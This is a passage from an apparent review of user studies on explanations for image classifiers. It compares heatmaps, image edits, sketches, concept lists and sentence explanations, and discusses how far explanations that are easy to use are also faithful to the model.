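Participants found it easier to connect pixels with meanings using overlays than using any of the other three versions, and they preferred overlays to the static pictures. The six editing menus, with two options each, allowed 64 different birds, which twelve participants found overwhelming. Still, in 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one thing at a time and put it back before trying the next, which isolates the effect of each change. Sixteen participants were confused by the static concept lists, and six of them used the edits to work out what the lists meant.

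Twenty of the 24 participants said that editing helped them understand the model's reasoning, but their ratings of understanding did not differ reliably between the four versions. The study did not score predictions of the model's output, so it doesn't show whether the feeling of understanding was justified. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already thought.

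*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, June 2026) replaces the heatmap with a drawing. Its program finds concepts such as a raised lip corner, extracts fine lines from the relevant parts of a face, and adjusts two dozen strokes until the sketch matches both the photograph and the predicted label. In interviews, people who couldn't describe a facial expression in words often pointed at the face or drew a curve, which is a good argument for explanations that show shapes.

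In the main experiment, 176 people saw each image for between a thirtieth and a sixth of a second and chose one of six expressions. At the shortest time, the sketches and simple outlines conveyed the classifier's label better than the photograph did, but with more time the photograph was better. Heatmaps were the least effective, though they appeared on a blank background without the face, where a blob over the mouth means very little. People did much better when the researchers instead masked the photograph so that only the important regions stayed visible.

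Participants had to read the expression in the image, which Zhang and colleagues note is different from predicting what the AI will do. They also describe the sketch as a rationalisation that goes beyond the classifier's own computation. The program pulls the strokes towards the predicted label, so a squinting face that the classifier calls "happy" might look happier in the sketch than it is. A test with wrong labels would show whether the sketches help people catch errors or make errors harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this, and their follow-up on skin lesions consisted of interviews with ten people without clinical training.

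### Which form helps with which task

Heatmaps have the best evidence from scored tests, but only for helping lay people notice when a classifier uses the wrong part of the picture. They are a poor choice when the two classes differ within the same region, as with foxes, or when the user wants to know whether a label is correct.

Pairs of images should show more clearly what changed, and participants in the StylEx study did recognise such changes on new faces. But recognising a change is easier than predicting a label from it, and there was no benefit in the synthetic experiment that Colin and colleagues describe. Editing a picture oneself seems better suited to people with time to explore, ideally with only one change allowed at a time, as Panigrahi and colleagues recommend.

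Short lists of attributes that people can see are suitable for warning them when a system fails. *ConEx* (2026) tested whether people could recognise concepts by asking 58 participants to match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and to describe each recognisable concept in a word or two. If people's descriptions of a concept differ widely, a designer should not include it in a list.

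An explanation written as a sentence is the easiest form to apply, but the least tested with people. In tests of the SAIA agent, a language model rather than a person turned each sentence into predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that language models standing in for users can bypass the explanation, so a good score may not mean that the explanation helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses human participants as well as language models, but for explanations of text. A similar experiment with images would be cheap to run. Half of the participants would read "the pedestrian detector gives higher scores at crosswalks", the other half would read nothing, and both groups would predict the detector's scores on the same twenty photographs.

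### Whether developers need explanations to be easy

Developers and auditors might object that these experiments test the wrong people. Someone who repairs or certifies a detector mainly needs an accurate description and can spend weeks on it, while Colin and colleagues' participants spent five to eight minutes. Colin and colleagues accept that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. A developer can also use a program to apply a rule with 300 terms.

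One result from Colin and colleagues seems to support the objection. They compared how useful each heatmap was with how faithful it was on a standard deletion test, and found that the two were at best weakly and possibly inversely related. Choosing heatmaps because people find them useful could therefore mean choosing less faithful ones.

Faithfulness still matters to users. Deletion scores measure it only roughly, since they vary with what replaces the deleted pixels. Unlike ratings, a prediction task also penalises false explanations, because a person who learns a false rule will predict the wrong labels.

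A description of a classifier can be perfectly faithful and still not help the reader. Colin and colleagues give the extreme case of a list of all the classifier's parameters, which does not bridge the semantic gap because nobody can apply it.

How much it matters that people can understand an explanation depends on the task. An auditor who wants to know whether a smile detector makes more mistakes on men than on women can run it on both and count the mistakes, without any explanation. A developer deciding which photographs to collect next has to recognise the cue the detector relies on. The developer could respond to "metal around the wheel" by collecting photographs of wooden carriages, but would not know what to collect from a rule with 300 terms.

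An explanation can be easy to use without being correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier's label "hockey arena" using two sets of labelled pictures. One set gave "grandstand, goal, ice-rink, scoreboard" and the other gave "plaything, road". Both lists are short enough for anyone to use, but they would lead people to expect different things of the same classifier. The first list sounds much more plausible, but that isn't evidence that it is correct.

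Experiments can measure how much correctness people can give up for a shorter explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has a suitable design. Participants learned to predict a simulated AI's labels for graphs of data over time, using heatmaps that overlapped the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Repeating the experiment with faces, and also varying the length of the explanation, would show a developer where a simpler description starts to make people's predictions less accurate.
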